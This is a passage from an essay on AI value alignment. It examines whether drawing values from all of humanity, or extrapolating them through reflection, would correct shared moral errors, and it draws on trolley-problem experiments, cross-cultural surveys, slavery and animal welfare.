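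Where the public disagreed with the Spec, the rankings don't show who was right. Participants who disliked the model's approach to conspiracy theories may have noticed real condescension in it, or they may have believed the theories. Drawing values from a wider group can add mistakes as well as remove them. In the data that Hanel and colleagues used, people in 28 countries gave domestic violence close to the lowest possible rating for justifiability, while the average in Rwanda was 4.5 out of 10. Most designers would not think a shift toward 4.5 corrected their group's bias, but they might also say this of a shift that did correct it.

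### Public input in 2026

The companies have continued to ask the public about AI, but the newest exercises are further from letting people help write the rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company is investing in. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* introduced a much longer document and described it as the company's own vision for the values and behavior of its model, Claude. According to that document, *Claude's Constitution*, many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models.

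Outside contributors can offset the leanings of a company's staff if their own leanings differ. Claude's contributions are less likely to do this, because each Claude model learned from human writing and from Anthropic's earlier training, so its suggestions may repeat what the staff already believe.

*What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, collected far more opinions than either of the earlier exercises. An AI interviewer talked with people in 159 countries and 70 languages about how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it. This removed the restriction to English readers, and the study covered about eight times as many countries as OpenAI's sample. But everyone interviewed was already a Claude user and had accepted an invitation to take part.

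The sample contains about one in every 100,000 people in the world. By Meng's formula, a correlation of 0.001 between taking part and holding some opinion would make the sample no more accurate on that opinion than ten people chosen at random worldwide. The interviews are better suited to finding out what kinds of hopes and fears exist. The same AI conducted all 81,000 interviews, so any tendency to steer conversations in some direction could have affected them all in the same way.

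Anthropic reports that hope and alarm about AI coexisted within each respondent more than they divided respondents into camps. A lawyer in Israel, for example, used AI to save time on contracts and feared losing the ability to read them unaided. This complicates comparisons between groups, because a survey that asks such a person to choose one answer will record one side of the conflict, perhaps depending on the day, and count the result as a difference between people. Extrapolating people's values would require finding out how each person would resolve the conflict.

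Three months after the interviews, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, whom the interviews had left out. Neither study asked people around the world, including those who have never used AI, what rules an AI should follow.

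## Evidence of errors that survive reflection and that nearly everyone shares

Surveys record people's values before any extrapolation. The best evidence on what reflection changes comes from people who think about moral problems for a living. To find mistakes that everyone shares, researchers have to look at judgments that appear in almost every country and practices that whole societies once accepted.

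### Professional philosophers and the order of two cases

In the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, a bystander can divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, the only way to stop it is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. Whether or not they're right, their answers shouldn't depend on which version they read first.

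Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order in which people see moral cases affects their answers, and by about as much in professional philosophers as in other people. The same two researchers then tried to reduce the effect. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and one other case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path.

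| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Since 4 is the neutral point, people rated diverting the boxcar as mildly good when they read about it first, and as mildly bad when they had just read about a worse way of killing someone. They seem to have matched their second answer to their first. When Switch came first, 24 percent of people gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45 percent when Push came first.

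Philosophers were no less affected by the order of the cases than other academics were, and the experiment was large enough to detect quite a small difference. Philosophers were also no less affected if they already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share giving both cases the same rating varied from 26 to 56 percent depending on the order, compared with 42 to 52 percent among the remaining philosophers. The order made a bigger difference among the ethics specialists, though that may be chance.

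Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Some participants read that one program would save 200 of them for certain, and that another had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read the same options described by how many people would die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths, and 32 percent when they read about lives saved. For non-philosophers, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. An AI that followed a majority vote of a few hundred philosophers would almost certainly take the gamble under one wording and refuse it under the other.

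Schwitzgebel and Cushman offer evidence against one defence of the philosophers, which is that they reasonably read "200 people will be saved" as *at least* 200 and "600 will die" as at least 600, so the wording did change the options. People who read a second scenario, with the opposite wording, gave answers closer to an even split, though the meaning of the sentences hadn't changed. Experts on framing should also have known that the numbers were supposed to be exact.

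The researchers asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides, thinking about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case, and waiting at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, and reflection changed their judgments. 39 percent of them rated their two trolley cases the same, compared with 54 percent of the others. But the order of the cases and the wording of the disaster scenarios affected them as much as they affected the others. In terms of the earlier model, reflection added a common shift and left the existing error roughly the same size.

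The order in which people consider cases can also affect which general principles they accept on reflection. In the 2012 experiment, philosophers judged the cases and then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Sixty-two percent accepted it after one order of cases and 46 percent after the other. The later experiment didn't reproduce this difference (the figures were 59 and 62 percent), so it may have been due to chance. But that experiment did find that reading Push instead of Drop changed philosophers' views on another principle, about harming people face to face.

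If an AI asked everyone about Switch first, the order would shift the whole group's answers in one direction, and consulting more people would not help. This is a procedural error, which doesn't fit neatly into either idiosyncrasy or group bias. Asking half of the people in each order would balance the two effects, but the average of two distorted answers could still be wrong.

### Replications, and the limits of 98 seconds

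In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases in a later, preregistered experiment, and the results were slightly more favorable to philosophers. In one scenario, a man can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. The question mentioned either the swimmers who would be saved or the fisherman who would die. The wording clearly swayed laypeople but not philosophers. Philosophers were swayed by the wording in a version of the disease problem, the most famous of the five. Across all five scenarios, the framing affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger in laypeople, but that difference could have been due to chance.

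Horvath and Wiegmann conceded that the laypeople's shark result would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, though they would bet on it replicating. They also found no sign of actor–observer bias, the tendency to judge an act differently when it is one's own, which Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich had reported in philosophers in 2013. So philosophers probably have an advantage on some questions, but nobody could have predicted which ones.

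Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an earlier study in which philosophers did unusually well on math problems with tempting wrong answers, so poor reasoning is not to blame. People can check their answers to those problems, but they never find out that they misjudged a trolley case.

These experiments involved much less reflection than extrapolation would. The typical participant told to reflect spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case. Many of the philosophers had spent years on such questions, which makes the result stronger evidence, but they still answered each case once, alone, without seeing how they would have answered in the other order. An AI could present the cases in both orders to simulated copies of the same person, show the person any conflict between the answers, and ask them to resolve it. The results surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who are still inclined to think that people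 with enough expertise would resist such effects.

Order effects are among the easier errors to catch because they make a person's answers conflict. If everyone in the designers' town gives pigs too little weight regardless of order or wording, checking for conflicting answers would not reveal the error.

### Judgments that turn up in every country

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analyzed 70,000 people's answers to three trolley cases on a public website. On average across countries, 81 percent would divert the trolley in Switch, 72 percent would divert it in Loop, where it would hit one worker whose body stops it before it can reach five others, and 51 percent would push a man off a footbridge. Support followed this order in all 42 countries.

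The countries differed in how many people accepted each sacrifice. Acceptance was lower in China and Japan than in the United States, and generally lower where people find it hard to form new relationships. Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because people tend to distrust anyone who would sacrifice one person for five, and being distrusted is a bigger problem for someone who can't easily find new friends. If so, some of the variation between countries comes from caution about reputation, and extrapolation might remove that variation.

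Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, found something similar with English and Chinese participants. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone, but the Chinese participants were less willing than the English to flip the switch. Both groups also rated how acceptable others would find sacrificing one person higher than their own likelihood of doing it, and this gap was wider among the Chinese participants.

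*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of pushing separately from other differences between the cases. It repeated, with 27,502 people in 45 countries, a 2009 study by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues, which found that Americans were less willing to accept a sacrifice when the killer had to use personal force, meaning his own muscles. In the new study, personal force lowered acceptability ratings on a nine-point scale by 0.59 points in Western countries, 0.85 in Eastern ones and 1.10 in Southern ones.

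The strict exclusions that Bago and colleagues had planned removed 81 percent of the participants, more than half of them because they already knew such dilemmas. Including the people who knew the dilemmas hardly changed the effect. It was less clear whether force matters more when the victim's death is a means of saving the others, because the evidence was strong in the West but inconclusive elsewhere.

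These samples probably make humanity look more uniform than it is. About a third of the people in the 42-country study were young, college-educated men, who may resemble one another wherever they live. There is less evidence from small-scale societies, and it is mixed. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less supportive than Canadians of sacrificing one person to save many, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among a horticultural population in Nicaragua. Neither result removes the pattern that the larger studies found, but a pattern that appears in every country is not necessarily shared by everyone.

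Other shared judgments are odder. Suppose a boy named Andy brings home a frog, knowing that it will upset his friend Janine but not caring whether it does. People tend to say that he upset her intentionally. If he knows instead that the frog will please her, and again doesn't care, they are less inclined to say that he pleased her intentionally. Knobe reports in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that children show this asymmetry by the age of four, as soon as they can grasp that Andy doesn't care. People also more readily say that someone *knew* about a bad side effect than about a good one, and this related effect appeared in China and South Korea as well as the West.

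Knobe concludes that intuitions about philosophical questions are surprisingly similar across groups. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2023) say his account is seriously mistaken and gives a misleading picture of the research. Knobe replies that many of the studies they cite do find differences, but that the main pattern still appears in each group. They disagree partly about which result to emphasize. A base drawn from one country would still show the main pattern but miss the differences.

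Groups can be similar to one another even when the people within each group disagree. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), Knobe cites a large international study that asked whether people could have free will if earlier events determined everything they did. Forty-seven percent of participants said yes and 53 percent said no, so about half of them must be wrong. If every culture splits in roughly this way, differences between cultures account for almost none of the variation, and ten people from one town are about as good a sample as ten from around the world.

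### Why a wider base makes no difference to a universal judgment

Nearly everyone thinks that pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. If this is a mistake, a base of all humanity will make it too, because there is no country where most people think the opposite. If it is correct, ten designers from one kind of town probably believe it already. The choice of base therefore doesn't make this judgment more accurate, though it does affect how strongly the base would object to pushing, since countries differ on that.

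Universal agreement on a judgment doesn't show whether reflection should preserve or remove it. Showing that the judgment is an error requires a different kind of argument.

### Debunking a judgment by explaining it

The philosopher Peter Singer and Greene offer such an argument, based on where a judgment comes from. For most of human history, people could kill one another only at close range, by hitting, stabbing or pushing. Humans who recoiled from that kind of violence within their own group probably did better, so we inherited the reaction. We did not evolve a similar reaction to killing someone by throwing a railway switch. On this account, we would feel that pushing is worse whether or not it is, so the feeling is not evidence that it is. Once we set the feeling aside, we are left with the judgment that five deaths are worse than one.

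The usual reply is that this argument would discredit too many moral judgments. Evolution presumably also shaped our beliefs that pain is bad and that death is worth preventing. If an evolutionary origin discredits a moral judgment, it discredits these too, and then we have no reason to prefer saving the five. Street's challenge to realism, described earlier, applies this broadly. Singer answers that evolution is unlikely to have favored caring about strangers as much as about one's own family, so this impartiality must come from reason. He may be right, but reason might only have extended an inherited concern for relatives to more people, and that inherited concern would be open to the same doubt.

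The philosopher Selim Berker also objected in 2009 that the claim about evolution adds little to the argument. The argument persuades us only if we already think it makes no moral difference whether a killer uses his hands or a lever. That is a moral judgment, and someone who rejects it can say that evolution gave us a reaction to something that matters.

The philosophers' experiment gives the debunkers some support. On average, people rated Push 1.6 points worse than Switch. Drop, which uses a death as a means but involves no pushing, was rated halfway between them, so about half of the gap came from physical contact. Yet when Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked directly whether harming one person to help several is worse when done in a personal, face-to-face way, about 60 percent of participants said it made no difference. About one in eight said it was worse, and more than a quarter said it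 was better. People's reaction to pushing therefore seems to conflict with a principle that most of them accept, and they could call it an error without relying on a theory of evolution.

Most of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which explains the other half of the gap between Push and Switch. Extrapolation might remove the half that people disown and leave the half they defend. If the half they defend is also a mistake, adding people or making their views more consistent would not expose it.

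It is uncertain how readily people would give up even the part they disown. Participants in the 45-country study who had met such dilemmas before still reacted to personal force, but they may not have known where their reaction came from. The explanation may also be incomplete. If strong emotion makes pushing seem worse, people might mind it less when the victim would only be injured. Jiang and Harvey found no such change, though they add that the theory behind the explanation doesn't clearly predict one.

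A debunker could make a similar argument about farm animals. Ancestors who felt a pig's fear as keenly as a child's would have had trouble eating pigs, so evolution may have dulled that sympathy in nearly everyone. This is a guess about the past, and it doesn't show how much weight pigs should get. But it does weaken the argument that they should get little because almost every culture has agreed on this.

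Whether any of this reveals an error depends on what standard we use to judge errors. On Street's view, a reaction with an ugly history is a mistake only if the person's other values count against keeping it.

### What past societies accepted

History seems to offer clearer cases. Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our own society is probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. He defines a catastrophe as serious wrongdoing on a very large scale, for which many people are responsible. His first argument is inductive, based on the fact that nearly every past society discriminated brutally, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and many of the people involved sincerely thought they were good. The Romans, for example, kept slaves and crucified people but were proud of having given up human sacrifice.

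Williams grants that some generation might be the first to get everything right, but he thinks his own is probably not it. The parents of such a generation would most likely have got nearly everything right, and his parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

The second argument relies on probability rather than history. A society can be wrong about who matters, what harms them, what it owes to the poor, how it punishes people and much else. Suppose that, for each of 15 independent questions, we are 95 percent sure we aren't making a catastrophic mistake. The chance that we have avoided such a mistake on all 15 is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent.

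The 54 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the 15 possible mistakes are independent. Some of them exclude each other, since a country can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance of at least one mistake would rise to 75 percent. But mistakes can also share a cause, such as a habit of ignoring those who can't complain. If a single cause produced either all 15 or none, the chance of any mistake would be only 5 percent, but a society that made one would make them all. Williams thinks his own figure is too low anyway, because a full list would be much longer than 15 and would include mistakes nobody has thought of.

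He addresses his argument to other moral realists. The historical half of it has the problem described earlier, that we judge the past by modern values, and a Roman could have made a similar list of our failings by Roman values.

A weaker version of the argument can withstand this objection. If the Romans and modern Americans disagree about slavery, at least one of the two societies is badly wrong. Across hundreds of societies with conflicting views, most were therefore wrong about something important, so a society picked at random probably has serious blind spots. We need to assume a common standard for this, but not that values have improved.

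### Whether change was progress

The hopeful conclusion that people correct their moral mistakes given enough time is harder to defend, because much of the world might have moved toward liberal values for other reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several in the Forethought essay. The move may have been a single large change that could easily have gone differently. If China had industrialized first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be more authoritarian. Liberal societies may also have spread because they did better economically after industrialization, or countries may have come to agree because disagreement makes trade harder and war more likely.

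None of these causes is much like reflection. The abolition of slavery spread partly because Britain put pressure on other countries, so the hundred governments that now condemn slavery did not all reach that view independently, though they may all be right. An AI that extrapolates values would simulate people learning and arguing. If trade and naval power caused most past changes in values, those changes are weak evidence about what learning and arguing would do.

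MacAskill and Moorhouse also think we overlook changes for the worse, partly because naming them means defending opinions that are now unpopular. They give an example from total utilitarianism, which counts every additional happy life as a gain. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the country would have more than a billion people, so on this view the fall in family size may have been an enormous loss. Most people will find that conclusion odd, but it shows how much a judgment about progress depends on the values of the person making it.

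### Slavery, and a base that includes the enslaved

If slavery was a grave error, as almost everyone now believes, would a wider base have corrected it at the time? The 1860 census counted about 31 million people in the United States, and nearly four million of them, or one in eight, were enslaved. In South Carolina, 57 percent of the population was enslaved.

If an AI had asked people in South Carolina in 1860 how much weight the freedom of enslaved people deserved, from 0 to 100, the free might have given an average answer of 10 and the enslaved 100. An AI that consulted only the free would have acted on 10, and one that consulted everyone in the state would have acted on 61. Including the enslaved removes much of the error in this case because their answers differ so strongly from those of the free. It would also reverse the result of a majority vote.

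In the country as a whole, the enslaved were too few for this. If free Americans averaged 30, including the enslaved would raise the answer only to 39, and the enslaved would lose a majority vote. Under CEV, they might still prevail by opposing slavery strongly enough to block it. But slaveholders also felt strongly, and they could have used the same rule to block abolition if the AI treated slavery as the status quo and abolition as the change that needed agreement. A veto protects victims only if the procedure requires consent to continue a practice as well as to start one.

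Ancient Rome is a harder case. People hated being slaves, but many who gained their freedom went on to own slaves, so people could evidently object to their own enslavement and still accept slavery as an institution. Asking the rest of the ancient world wouldn't have helped much, because slavery was common there too. An AI that asked everybody for their moral opinion of slavery might have found something close to a humanity-wide bias, but if it had asked what they wanted for themselves, it would have found millions of people who wanted to be free. A base that includes the victims is therefore most useful when the AI counts what people want for their own lives and doesn't ask them only for general principles.

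### Victims who cannot be in the base

Pigs can't express an opinion or objection that the AI would count, so the correction that might have worked in South Carolina wouldn't help them. Everyone in a base of all humanity belongs to the species that benefits. Some people object on the animals' behalf, but they are a small minority, and the rest of the base has an interest in disagreeing with them.

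The stakes could be very large even if pigs matter much less than people. Williams supposes that a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human and that the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year, which would then be as bad as killing a million people. He doesn't claim that either assumption is true.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more cases like this one. People may design digital minds that never complain, even if those minds are badly off. People who will never exist can't protest that nobody created them, though some moral views count their absence as a loss. In such cases, no living group has both the motive and the ability to speak up for the victims.

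One could give animals the benefit of the doubt, as some people do when they stop eating meat. Williams thinks such caution works poorly as a general policy, because on many questions either choice could be catastrophic. For example, if fetuses have a full right to life, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year, but if they have none, society may be pressuring a similar number of women to take on life-changing burdens for no good reason.

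### Why averaging loses dissenters and argument may not

One could object that these errors were never universal. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned slaveholding in the fourth century, and Plutarch argued against eating animals in the first or second. If some people saw the truth even then, the ideas needed to correct the errors already existed, and a base of all humanity would have included those ideas.

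Even when a group includes a few dissenters, averaging its members' values gives them almost no influence. Suppose that 99 percent of people give animals a weight of 40 and 1 percent give them 100. The average is 40.6. The dissenters have no effect on the outcome of a vote, or of a rule that acts only where most people agree. A group of ten people picked at random would have a 90 percent chance of including no dissenters.

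An argument can spread, however. In 1688, four members of the Quaker and Mennonite community in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery that asked how their neighbors would like to be slaves themselves. In a poll of Quakers that year, the four signers' views would have looked like noise. Local Quaker meetings passed the protest up to the yearly meeting, which declined to act on it, and some Quakers went on owning slaves. But others took up the case, and in 1776 the yearly meeting in Philadelphia forbade its members to own slaves.

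A dissenter has a fixed share of influence over an average but can gain influence in an argument. If each person who holds a view persuades one more in every generation, its share of the population can grow from 1 percent to 64 percent in six generations. This is the best reason to extrapolate people as if they had "grown up farther together". It is also a reason to include people from many backgrounds, even if their votes would barely move the average, because one of them might bring an argument that the rest have never heard.

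But false views can spread in the same way. Forethought warns that some ideas might be so catchy that people who consider them are likely to adopt them, and that these ideas might then discourage people from changing their minds again. Argument corrects a shared error only if true views have some advantage over false ones, and Williams doubts that their advantage is large enough today. He notes that many Americans reject evolution and believe that vaccines cause autism, although experts overwhelmingly disagree. In ethics, there isn't even an expert consensus.

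Argument also takes time, and it took the Quakers 88 years. Williams describes how the United States nearly cut the argument over slavery short. In 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and barred later amendments on the matter. Too few states ratified it. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong.
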